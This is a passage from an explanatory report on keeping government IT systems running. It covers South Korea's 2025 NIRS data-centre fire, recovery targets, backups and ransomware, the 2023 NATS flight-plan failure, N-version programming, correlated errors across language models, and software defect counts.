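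The blackout also shows that distance between sites offers limited protection when they share a grid. A main site in Madrid and a backup in Lisbon would have lost grid power together, and both would then have competed with hospitals for diesel. The rest of the European system was largely unaffected, apart from a brief disturbance in a small area of southwest France.

### The South Korean data centre fire

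The National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs South Korea's state data centres. On 26 September 2025, a fire started in one computer room at its Daejeon centre during work to make the building safer. The fire stopped all 709 government systems at the centre.

*AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), traces the problem back to 2012. The centre had opened with a separate battery room in the basement, but after introducing a government cloud it put batteries in the computer rooms. In 2014 it began to use lithium-ion batteries, which can overheat in a chain reaction that is very hard to stop. A fire at a private data centre in 2022 alerted NIRS to the danger, and in 2024 it started work on moving the batteries back to the basement.

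The state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, published its findings in September 2026. NIRS had given the electrical work to two companies for 3.04 billion won, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). One handed its whole share to the other. The other subcontracted its own share to a third company, which passed the battery work to two firms not registered for electrical work. Nobody from the first company attended any of the ten progress meetings. NIRS knew outside workers were coming but did not check who they were.

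The workers switched off only one of eight battery racks and did not properly insulate the cable ends. The auditor presumes that sparks between two racks started the fire, at about 20:15. Kim (김) reports in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* that NIRS had written instructions for battery fires the year before, but that the only copy was on one employee's PC. Its fire drills lasted about ten minutes and did not cover batteries.

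The instructions required staff to cut the power to the room before the firefighters arrived, but they did not. They also asked the firefighters to hold back on using water because they feared it would damage the network. The power to the burning room went off at 23:02. Firefighters began to use water at 23:13, about three hours after the fire started, according to Herald Business's *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”* (2026). Early the next morning, staff shut down all the centre's systems, and the fire was out at 18:00 that day.

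Fire inspectors wanted to examine the centre in 2024 and might have prevented this, but NIRS refused to let them into the computer rooms, including the one that later burned, because the area was a "security zone". The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* puts the decision to inspect five months before the fire, but Herald Business dates the inspection to May 2024, which would have given NIRS sixteen months to act on the results. An agency can protect secrets by vetting and escorting inspectors, so secrecy is a weak reason to avoid an inspection altogether.

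### Ninety-five days of recovery

Most of the servers had not burned, but technicians couldn't restart them until they had repaired the air conditioning, then the network equipment, and cleaned dust out of the rooms next to the fire. About 15% of the systems were working on the sixth day, according to 비즈한국's *Fire at the National Information Resources Service*, a machine-translated report from a Korean business news site. NIRS restored 693 systems in Daejeon by 14 November and moved the last 16 to a centre in Daegu by 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

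The backups were of limited use. Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, meaning a prepared way to restart the service elsewhere, and NIRS used just seven of these. Kim reports that 237 of 690 backup facilities were in the same room as the originals. An inventory of backups should therefore record which room each backup is in, as well as which machine.

The worst loss was G-Drive, which stored civil servants' working files online. NIRS had not backed it up because the files were large and had no fixed structure, so they cannot be recovered. *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* (Jennings-Trace, 2025) puts the loss of data that had no backup at more than 850 terabytes.

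NIRS also had no target times for restoring different kinds of system, so its staff began with the most damaged rooms. Of the 58 systems with the highest recovery priority, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, and 10 of those took more than four.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. NIRS put it at 59.7 billion won at the market value of the lost assets, or 107 billion at replacement cost. A study the auditor commissioned from the Korean Association for Public Administration estimated it at 351.1 billion won, or about $260 million. Of this, 101.7 billion was direct damage to buildings and equipment, close to NIRS's replacement figure. The other 249.4 billion was for lost files, civil servants' lost productivity and the public's lost time.

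The dispute is therefore mostly about what to count. The 351.1 billion won figure depends on an assumed price for an hour spent queuing at a counter, so it is less certain than it looks. But 59.7 billion won is too low to use when deciding how much to spend on prevention. It values old equipment at its second-hand price, although the government had to buy new machines, and it leaves out the public's losses. The cabinet approved 178.2 billion won in emergency funds for the recovery alone.

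The fire led to some overdue checks. *국정자원 불난 뒤에도…환경공단 서버 17곳 '가정용 멀티탭' 꽂아 썼다*, from the Seoul newspaper Segye Ilbo (세계일보), reports that an audit a month later found 17 server racks running off household power strips at the state environment corporation's data centre. In early 2026 the interior ministry surveyed 1,459 public facilities and found 56 that still did not keep lithium batteries properly separate from other equipment. Under procurement rules reported in 이데일리's *제2의 국자원 화재, 제도적으로 막는다* (2026), only firms with relevant experience may bid for public work on such batteries. That rule would have done little in Daejeon without a check on who actually did the work.

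### How quickly, and with how much data lost

A recovery plan needs two numbers for each system. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest acceptable time until the service works again. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the longest acceptable period of lost data, counted back from the failure.

Suppose the benefit office receives 1,000 claims an hour from 8:00, copies its data every midnight, and burns down at 16:00. It loses 8,000 claims, however quickly it gets new servers. If it had sent every change to another site within five minutes, it would have lost at most about 83. If Marta applied that morning, the office needs a short RPO to keep her claim and a short RTO so that she doesn't wait two months for her rent money while it rebuilds the system.

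South Korea used to grade its systems largely by number of users. As a result, some systems with a large effect on people's lives received low grades, and NIRS restored them late, according to ZDNet Korea's *국정자원 화재 재발 막는다* (2026). The number of users is a poor measure because it leaves out people who depend on a system without logging in. A forest-fire control system may have only a few dozen operators, but everyone living in a valley may rely on it for warnings.

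The government has since regraded all 15,033 public systems by their effect on people's lives. Segye Ilbo (세계일보) reports the new recovery times:

| Grade | Systems, August 2026 | Maximum recovery time | Planned arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, core national systems | 73 (0.5%) | 1 hour | Two live sites |
| A2, essential public services | 157 (1.0%) | 3 to 12 hours | Standby site |
| A3, important administration | 671 (4.5%) | 1 to 5 days | Replicated data |
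| A4, everything else | 14,132 (94.0%) | 3 weeks | Off-site backup |

The arrangements come from the strategy committee's draft of February 2026, which also proposed an RPO of zero for A1 systems and a few minutes for A2 and A3. By October the number of A1 systems had risen to 76, including the police emergency line, resident registration, earthquake warnings and the forest-fire control system.

A review board raised or lowered the grades agencies requested, which is useful because every agency has a reason to call its own system vital. The grades still depend on judgement. The committee's draft gave disease control as an example of A2 and budget accounting of A3, but both ended up in A1.

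### What a one-hour target requires

The one-hour limit for recovery runs from the first alarm until a clerk can open a file. If staff take ten minutes to notice the failure, fifteen to decide that the main site is lost, ten to redirect the network and fifteen to check the data, they have ten minutes to spare. In Daejeon, nearly three hours passed before anyone cut the power to the burning room. An official on duty at night must therefore have the authority to switch sites without first getting a minister's approval.

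A standby site, where servers sit idle until someone starts them, may also be too slow. South Korea's National Health Insurance Service told the strategy committee that its standby system takes an hour and a half on average to start. A1 systems therefore need a second site that is already running. Their target is stricter than Korea's rules for finance, which give banks three hours to restore core business and insurers 24 hours.

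Everything an A1 system depends on must also recover within the hour. If resident registration comes back in 40 minutes but its login service is graded A2, people may be unable to use it for half a day. A board that grades systems one by one can miss this, so it also needs the dependency map.

Most of these targets are still plans. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* reports that the government intends to finish disaster recovery for 13 core systems in the first half of 2027. By then, the government also plans to copy the data of 121 other Daejeon systems to a centre in Gongju in real time. The servers to run those systems in Gongju will not all be ready until 2028, so a failure at Daejeon before then could leave some systems with their data safe but no servers prepared to run them. The Daejeon centre is due to close by 2030.

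The targets were also controversial. One member of the committee's task force argued that 12 hours and five days were too lax for systems in a modern cloud, but impossible to meet for old systems whose replacement servers must be bought through government procurement. Both complaints can be right. A ministry that plans to replace its servers after a disaster should arrange the purchase beforehand, because otherwise it will not sign the order within five days.

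South Korea now requires bodies with disaster recovery systems to run at least one realistic drill a year. Its model is the state nuclear power company, which cuts the power to its headquarters without warning. The company told the committee that this takes determination from the person in charge, because a realistic drill interrupts work.

### Choosing a second site

The arrangements for a second site differ mainly in how much is already running there.

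| Arrangement | At the second site | Data lost | Practical distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-site (cold) backup | Copies on disk or tape | Everything since the last copy, often a day | Any | Lowest |
| Replicated data | Constantly updated data, no running servers | Seconds to minutes | Hundreds of kilometres or more | About 0.8 billion won per system |
| Standby site | The same data, plus servers ready to start | Seconds to minutes | Hundreds of kilometres or more | In between |
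| Two live sites | A full working copy | None, if both sites confirm every change | Tens of kilometres | About 16 billion won per system |

The prices are averages from South Korea's 2026 budget, in which the government set aside 212 billion won to give 13 systems two live sites and 94 billion to replicate the data of 121 others. By these averages, two live sites cost about twenty times as much per system as data replication, but the 13 are among the government's largest systems, so the difference for any one system is probably smaller. Together the two programmes cost less than the auditor's estimate of the damage from one fire.

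Cold backup is cheap because nobody has to buy a second set of servers until they need them, but this also makes recovery slow. Copying 850 terabytes back over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take nearly eight days, even if the new servers were already in place. The National Health Insurance Service expects recovery from an off-site backup to take four weeks or more. If that is typical, many A4 systems will miss their three-week target.

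Two live sites have the opposite problem, because distance slows them down. To lose no data, the main site must wait after each change until the other site confirms it. Light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip takes half a millisecond to a site 50 kilometres away and 3 milliseconds to one 300 kilometres away. Nobody would notice the delay on one claim, but a payment run that makes a million changes one after another would take 8 minutes longer at 50 kilometres and 50 minutes longer at 300.

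As the distance between two live sites grows, they become slower until the delay is unacceptable. Hwang Gyu-cheol, the official in charge of the Korean reforms, said that running two live sites becomes impossible with distance, but the limit depends on the program. A payment system that can send changes in batches can work over much greater distances than one that waits after every line. But the same flood, earthquake or blackout could hit sites that are close together, so the most important systems also need a copy farther away, even if it is a few minutes old.

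Two live sites also need a rule for when the link between them breaks. Without one, each may continue alone as if the other had failed. If Marta then changes her bank account, one site will have the new number and the other will have the old one. The usual solution is a small third site that determines which of the two may continue. Donnellan and colleagues warn more generally that spreading live work across several sites makes synchronisation more complex and can introduce weaknesses that go unnoticed.

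### Why ransomware needs an offline copy

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that nobody can read them without a key, which the attackers offer to sell. Replication gives no protection against it. When ransomware encrypts a claim at the main site, the replication software copies the encrypted version to the second site, usually within seconds. Two live sites would have kept South Korea's services running through the fire, but a ransomware attack could leave the agency with unreadable data at both.

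In June 2024, attackers encrypted systems at a temporary national data centre in Surabaya, Indonesia, that many government bodies shared. Immigration checks and other services failed, and queues built up at airports. The government refused to pay the ransom. Officials then admitted that most of the data at the centre had no backup. Backups had been optional for the agencies that used it. The attackers later published a decryption key free of charge, but recovery plans should not rely on that happening.

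An offline copy is one that attackers cannot reach over the network, such as a tape in a safe or a disk that staff connect only while copying. Some storage services offer similar protection by blocking changes to a copy, and its deletion, until a set date. This works only if the main system's administrators cannot lift the restriction, because attackers often begin by stealing an administrator's password.

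The age of the backups also matters. If an agency keeps only seven daily copies and discovers the damage after ten days, every copy may contain encrypted files. To guard against this, it can also keep weekly copies for three months and monthly copies for a year, which adds only about 25 copies. The older copies are a last resort, because after restoring a month-old copy the agency would have to ask everyone who applied in the past month to apply again.

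Offline copies are a poor substitute for replication when a building burns down, because they are older and slower to restore. A vital system needs both. The strategy committee's definitions likewise require separate backups even for systems with disaster recovery. Staff should regularly rebuild a whole system from the offline copy, on clean machines, and have a clerk open a few claims whose contents the clerk already knows. Otherwise they may discover during an attack that the backup is missing the encryption keys or an essential table.

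### Estonia's copy in Luxembourg

All of these copies could still be lost if they are in one country and that country is invaded. Estonia, a small state on Russia's border, keeps copies of its most important databases in a "data embassy", a data centre in Luxembourg. A treaty gives the premises protections similar to an embassy's, so Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without Estonia's permission. An ordinary contract with a foreign cloud company would leave the data more exposed to local courts and police.

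The distance protects Estonia's data from a disaster at home but makes confirming every change at both sites impractical. Luxembourg is about 1,600 kilometres from Tallinn in a straight line, so the million-change payment run would take almost four and a half hours longer if each change had to wait for confirmation. A copy that is a few minutes old is more realistic. The treaty does not stop ransomware, so a data embassy permanently connected to the main system still needs an offline copy.

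Estonia also has to trust Luxembourg to keep its promise and to provide power and a network connection in a crisis. The copy is only useful if someone can start it when the government's offices are out of reach. Officials outside the capital, and preferably some outside the country, would need the passwords, technical knowledge and legal authority to manage the state's records from abroad.

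## Building backups that do not share the same bug

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the main computer that processes flight plans for British air traffic control, and then its backup. The two machines had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, so a power cut or a small fire would probably have spared one of them. But both ran the same program, so the flight plan triggered the same bug in each.

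### How one flight plan stopped both systems

An independent panel traced the path of a flight plan in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that crossed UK airspace, where NATS runs the main air traffic services.

1. The airline filed its route as a list of waypoints, which are named positions on the map. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, added more waypoints and sent the longer list to NATS.
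2. The NATS program found the waypoint where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then searched for the one where it would leave.
3. It rejected the first two candidates, as it should have, because Eurocontrol had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan.
4. The third candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program accepted the match.
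5. The aircraft now seemed to leave UK airspace before it had entered. The program treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, so that controllers would not receive it.

The backup took over, received the same plan and went through the same steps. Both systems were out of action about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800, and NATS had to restrict flights. Nobody reported a safety incident, but cancellations and delays affected more than 700,000 passengers. The panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

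Restarting the system did not help, because the flight plan was still at the front of the queue and stopped the program again each time. NATS contacted the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, only after four hours. The supplier estimates that within 30 minutes it then found the solution, which was to move the plan out of the queue.

NATS's design document required the program to handle duplicate names, but the supplier missed this requirement when writing the code. The program then processed more than 15 million flight plans before one had the combination of route and names that exposed the mistake.

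According to an addendum to the review, the original 2018 version of the program had the same gap, but it also had a separate check that would have detected the nonsensical result, sent the plan to a person and let the program keep running. The supplier lost that check when it rewrote much of the program in 2021. A backup still running the 2018 version would probably have handled this plan without failing, but it might have failed on others, since the rewrite was needed for a change in how aircraft use Scottish airspace.

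Besides using a different program for the backup, another possible remedy was to quarantine the plan, meaning set it aside and continue with the rest. The panel concluded that the system should have been able to do this. NATS objected that the program could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. That is a good reason to stop if several plans fail in a row, but a weak reason to give the backup the same plan that has just stopped the main system. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented this.

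### Letting several programs vote

Design diversity means building redundant copies differently so that they are less likely to share a bug. The best-known form is N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. Several teams write the program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and a small program called a voter compares their results and takes the majority.

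Comparing two versions of a program can reveal a mistake but not which version is wrong. With three, two correct versions can outvote a wrong one. The voter, the component that compares their outputs, must be simple and well tested because it is a single point of failure. It also needs rules for which differences matter. If one version of a benefit program rounds each week's payment and another rounds only the monthly total, their totals may differ by a few cents without either being wrong.

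Voting is attractive because it is assumed that the versions fail independently. Suppose each of three versions fails on 1 case in 1,000. Under that assumption, a two-of-three vote fails only when at least two versions do, which would happen in about 3 cases in a million. The vote would be more than 300 times as reliable as a single version.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The most famous test of this assumption appeared in 1986. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson collected 27 programs that students at two American universities had written from the same specification. Each program had to determine from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile at an approaching object, a small but realistic task for a system that must not fail.

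The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. They received 15 worked examples for finding bugs, and each program then had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same bugs from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the accepted programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results was wrong.

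The 27 programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If each program had failed independently at its observed rate, this would have happened only about 127 times. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

One shared mistake arose in testing whether three points lay on a straight line. Some students measured the angle between the points but forgot that 180 degrees, like zero, means a straight line. Another mistake was to compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. Programs from both universities shared failures, so one lecturer's teaching was not the cause. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone.

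### The objections and the reply

The experiment annoyed supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes the objections and answers them at length, in an irritated tone.

The critics mainly objected that the students had used a casual programming process. They argued that proper rules for development, testing and isolation would have eliminated most of the shared faults before the programs were accepted. They pointed to their own experiment, in which six teams each wrote a flight control program in a different language. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

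Knight and Leveson reply that the UCLA team counted identical faults, but voting among programs depends on whether they fail on the same input, which can happen even when their faults are different and in different places. They also argue that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long because it dictated much of the design, which left the teams little room to differ. As for quality, their own programs failed on average only 7 times in 10,000, a lower rate than in the earlier UCLA experiments that published one.

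Their best evidence is a later experiment led by NASA, in which teams at four universities wrote 20 versions of a program. Those versions did not fail independently either. The teams used a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics helped analyse the results.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised a more reasonable objection. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the failed versions produce the same wrong answer, because the voter can detect a problem when their answers differ. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that gives no answer has still failed. That is right for a missile defence system with seconds to act, but a benefit office can often pass a puzzling claim to an official. Joseph's objection is weaker when the answer can only be yes or no, because two versions that are both wrong about whether Marta qualifies must give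 the same answer.

The small size of the programs is a stronger objection. The students' Pascal programs averaged 554 lines, and the UCLA team's Pascal version had 1,288. A national benefit system can have millions of lines, many of them connecting one part to another, and these experiments don't show whether separate teams would share more or fewer mistakes there. Knight and Leveson claim only that independence did not hold for their program.

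In one experiment, a vote among three versions of a program failed on about 4 cases in 100,000 on average, compared with 70 for a single version. Voting therefore made the system about 18 times as reliable. If the versions had failed independently, it would have been more than 600 times as reliable.

### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why teams that never meet can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. Suppose we pick a program at random from all those that competent teams might write from one specification, and let θ(x) (theta) be the chance that it fails on the input x. θ is near zero for an easy claim and high for a claim that confuses many programmers.

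Now pick two programs separately. For any given input x, the choice of the first program has no influence on the choice of the second, so the chance that both fail is:

θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

To get the chance that both fail on an input that arrives in ordinary use, take the average over all inputs, written E:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The last step uses the definition of variance, Var, which measures how much θ differs from one input to another. E[θ] is the failure rate of a single version, so E[θ]² is the probability that two versions would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance is the extra risk on top of that, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. That is hardly ever true in practice.

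Suppose 1% of claims are hard, with θ = 0.1, and θ = 0 for the rest. A single version fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of all claims, or 1 in 1,000. Two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000. A two-of-three vote fails when at least two versions fail, and the chance of this on a hard claim is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

| What fails | On a hard claim | On all claims | If failures were independent |
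|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two versions together | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A two-of-three vote | 2.8% | 2.8 in 10,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

Voting reduces failures to less than a third of a single version's rate, but assuming that versions fail independently underestimates the remaining failures by a factor of nearly 100. If one version has failed, the claim must be a hard one, so a second version has a 10% chance of failing too. This corresponds to a β of about 10% in the beta-factor model.

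Adding versions also helps less than one might expect. In an invented but plausible example from Eckhardt and Lee, a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. An engineer who assumed the versions fail independently would calculate that five are enough to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but it would need seventeen.

Voting makes a wrong result more likely for inputs where θ is above 0.5, because most programmers get those cases wrong and the majority usually will too. Suppose 60% of programmers would read "monthly income" as the wages that arrive in a calendar month. A single program then has a 60% chance of wrongly refusing Marta, but a vote among three has a 65% chance and a vote among five has a 68% chance. If the specification itself requires the calendar-month reading, every version will refuse her, so some states also consider separate encodings of the same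 law.

The model assumes that all the teams come from the same population. An agency can try to get fewer joint failures than it would under that assumption by making the teams work differently. For example, one team could calculate entitlement month by month and another from a full year's payslips. If the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other, joint failures can be rarer than if the teams failed independently. The agency will rarely know in advance whether this is true, but it can at least avoid giving all the teams the same textbook, code library and consultant.

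Shared tests can also make versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses how removing bugs makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. If every team uses the agency's standard test claims, they will all fix the bugs those claims reveal, and the remaining bugs are more likely to be ones the versions share.

An agency that needs extreme reliability also cannot confirm by direct measurement that its versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level. A target of one failure in a billion hours means one failure in about 114,000 years, which is too long to test. Most public offices need far less reliability than this, and they can usefully compare versions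 on a few million old claims.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Copies of a learned model share their faults, just like copies of an ordinary program. An input that misleads one copy misleads every copy, whether by accident or because someone worded an application to exploit a weakness. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so copies can give different answers to the same question. Asking several times and taking the majority answer removes some of that random variation, but not a mistake the model tends to make.

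A backup model from a different company may not be enough, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues studied this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public collections of test results, covering 349 and 71 models, and a set of 20 models that rated job applicants. For the test results, they took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

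Kim and colleagues found that different models often gave the same wrong answers. Some of this agreement was unsurprising, because models from the same family share much of their training. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A government that bought both for safety would have had almost no diversity, and the contracts would not have shown this. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so an agency that picks the two best models may get two that make the same mistakes.

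Some models will inevitably choose the same wrong answer on a multiple-choice test, because the number of options is limited. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) accounted for this when it examined 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested had answered wrongly. Each question had nine wrong answers. If the models had picked among them at random, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of the models. Its actual share was often much higher, and sometimes 100%.

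A more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), is closer to the work of a government office. It compares 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since the vote includes weaker models and nobody can be sure beforehand which model will be best. But 15 reasonably accurate models with independent errors should have easily beaten any one of them.

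The same results suggest a better use for several models, which is to send every case they disagree on to an official. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so in nearly all the cases where the majority was wrong, at least one model disagreed with it and an official would have caught the problem. But officials would also have to look at every case where the majority was right and a single weak model was wrong, and with 15 models that could be a large share of the work. Two or three well-chosen models would be more practical, though they would miss more.

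Language models have also led people to experiment again with N-version programming for ordinary software. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that writing N versions used to cost around N times as much as writing one, but models now write code cheaply. If the same model writes every version, though, the versions may share its misunderstandings, as the students shared theirs. An agency that tries this should at least use different models and have people write one of the versions. It should then count how often the versions fail on the same test cases instead of assuming that this is rare.

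### Ethereum's separate clients

Ethereum is an example of design diversity in daily use. It is a public blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers around the world keep in agreement. Each computer runs software called a client. Several independent teams have written clients in different programming languages from a common specification, and the people who run the computers choose which clients to use.

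There is no central voter. Instead, computers called validators vote on each addition to the ledger, with votes weighted by the amount of money their owners have deposited. An entry becomes final, meaning practically irreversible, when validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it. The effect of a bug therefore depends on how many validators run the faulty client:

- If the client has less than a third of the votes, the others can still reach two-thirds and the ledger continues.
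- If it has more than a third and crashes, the ledger can no longer make entries final until enough validators recover.
- If it has more than two-thirds and accepts an invalid entry, it can make that entry final on its own, and the correct clients are outvoted.

In December 2025, a bug in a client called Prysm tested this shortly after a network upgrade. Certain messages from other computers made Prysm repeat so many calculations that it ran out of capacity, and many validators that used it stopped voting. Participation fell to about 75%. Entries still became final because the validators with other clients could supply the necessary two-thirds, and Prysm's developers soon gave operators a setting that avoided the problem. The affected owners lost some income. If twice as many validators had been running Prysm, the same bug would probably have stopped entries from becoming final.

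The margin was only about eight percentage points, so an agency that copies this arrangement should monitor each version's share as well as the number of versions. People tend to choose the most popular software because it has the best documentation and the most experienced staff, which gradually reduces the diversity. Ethereum's arrangement has an advantage over a spare program that sits idle for years, because all the clients process real transactions every day and their developers find out quickly when one can no longer process them correctly.

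### When versions disagree about a claim

Engineers of physical systems can often choose a safe response for when two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson's original article describes two examples. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and if their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On the railway around Gothenburg, Sweden, the signals turned red if the system's two programs disagreed.

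A benefit claim has no safe default when two versions of the system disagree. If one would pay Marta and the other would refuse her, refusing may leave her unable to pay the rent, paying may waste public money, and holding the claim for review is in effect a temporary refusal. The agency has to decide beforehand who resolves the disagreement, how quickly, and what Marta receives in the meantime.

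We can compare the options using the earlier example, in which 1% of claims are hard and θ = 0.1. Suppose an office answers yes or no to a million claims a year, and officials always resolve disputed claims correctly.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions a year | Claims sent to officials |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 1,000 | 0 |
| Three versions, majority decides | 280 | 0 |
| Two versions, officials decide disputes | 100 | 1,800 |
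| Three versions, officials decide disputes | 10 | 2,700 |

Two versions with human review make fewer mistakes than three versions with a majority vote, and they save the cost of writing a third program. If an official needs half an hour for each disputed claim, 1,800 claims take 900 hours, roughly half of one person's working year. Real officials will make some mistakes, especially if they learn that the computer's majority is usually right and start approving it without reading the file. It may help to show them the facts and the point of disagreement, but not which answer got more votes.

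For a payment that someone needs to live on, a sensible rule is to pay provisionally if the official can't decide within a few days, and to settle the difference later. For a building permit, where a wrong approval could injure people, the default should be to wait. In both cases the agency should record the disagreement in the file and, if it refuses the applicant, tell her about the disagreement. The disagreement is good evidence that the case was arguable, and she may need it for an appeal.

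The number of disputes is also useful. If it is normally 50 a week and jumps to 5,000 after a change in the law, one of the versions almost certainly applies the change incorrectly. The office should then hold the affected decisions until it knows which version is wrong, because a queue of 5,000 urgent claims would overwhelm the officials.

### Deciding whether diversity is worth the cost

NATS told the panel that it had not used different software for its backup because of the cost of developing, integrating and proving the safety of a second program. It does use different backup software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio communication with aircraft. Neither NATS nor its supplier knew of any air traffic organisation that used different backup software for flight plans.

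An agency can roughly calculate whether a different backup program is worth buying. Suppose a failure like the one in August 2023 costs £90 million and happens once in 20 years, an average of £4.5 million a year. If the program would prevent half of these failures, it is worth up to £2.25 million a year. The estimate should include the losses of airlines and passengers, who bore most of the damage. A supplier that bears little of the cost of an outage has little reason to pay for a second program unless its contract or regulator requires one.

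The agency has to keep paying for the second program after it is written. Whenever the law changes, programmers must update both versions, test them and compare them, all by the same deadline. Agencies with old systems often have too few people who understand even one version. If the agency can't keep two good teams for ten years, it may end up with one good program and a neglected one whose false alarms everyone ignores.

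Knight and Leveson expected that most projects could not afford to duplicate a whole system, and suggested duplicating only the functions whose failure would do the most damage. In a benefit system, those might be the few hundred lines that decide who qualifies and how much they get. A single program could still print the letters and manage the appointments.

An even cheaper option is a small, separately written program that checks results without recalculating them. It could reject a flight that leaves a country before entering it, or a benefit payment ten times the legal maximum, and send only that case to a person. It would miss wrong answers that look plausible, including Marta's refusal. But a few lines of such checks in the 2018 version of the NATS program would have kept the system running, as long as nobody left them out when rewriting the program.

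## Testing, proving and changing a large codebase

Any program with a million lines of code contains bugs that nobody has found. An agency can estimate how many there are, test for the common ones and prove that a small part of the program has none. It also has to keep changing the program, and each change can add a bug or expose an old one.

### Estimating how many bugs remain

Defect density is the number of bugs per 1,000 lines of code. It is a crude measure, but *Software is infrastructure* (2025) quotes the view that no measure predicts error rates better than the number of lines of code.

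Coverity is a tool that searches code for common programming mistakes without running it. In March 2025 it listed 22,449 unresolved warnings in a 21.7-million-line copy of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, or 1.03 per 1,000 lines (Coverity Scan, *xvim/linux-kernel*, 2025). In August a scan of another copy, covering 14.1 million lines, found 0.75 per 1,000 (Coverity Scan, *ChelsyRatnawat/linux*, 2025). At these rates, a benefit system with a million lines of code would have roughly 750 to 1,030 suspected bugs.

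The real number could be well outside this range. Some warnings are false alarms, as TechWeb's *Open Source Quality Improving, But Development Assumptions Need Revising* points out. The tool also misses many bugs because it has no information about what the program is meant to do. It would give no warning about the rule used to refuse Marta.

Bug density also depends on when people count the bugs. *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026), which promotes a new way of designing software, reports on a project with 22,444 lines of code. The developers found 4.90 bugs per 1,000 lines during testing (about 110 in total) but only 0.089 after release (about 2). A supplier could quote either figure for the same program, so an agency should ask how the supplier found the bugs and how long people had been using the program by then.

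Defect density is also a poor target. A team that deletes 100,000 unused, bug-free lines has improved the program but raised its defect density. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), a study of 19 developers at one company, counted bugs per task because much of the developers' work was changing or removing code.

The number of known bugs can jump when people get better tools. Until early 2026, each new version of Linux fixed about 500 security flaws. Version 7.2 fixed more than 1,500, as AI models searched its roughly 40 million lines, according to *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). Most of those flaws had probably been there for some time. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites a study of OpenBSD, an operating system written with great attention to security, in which the median flaw survived for at least 2.6 years. People reported fewer flaws in the original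 code over time, so the repairs helped, but new code kept adding more.

### Why some bugs take years to appear

Adams (1984), in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, studied how often individual bugs in IBM's software caused problems for customers. A few caused trouble often, and customers found them early. But about a third were so rare that a single customer would run into a given one about once in 5,000 years of use.

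Rare bugs can cause frequent problems if there are many of them and many people use the program. Suppose a program has 300 bugs that each appear once in 5,000 years of use. An office with one copy would see one of them about every 17 years. If 1,000 offices used the program, they would see about 60 a year between them, and nearly every one would be new to the people who had to fix it. A single national system that does the work of those 1,000 offices would probably have a similar number of failures.

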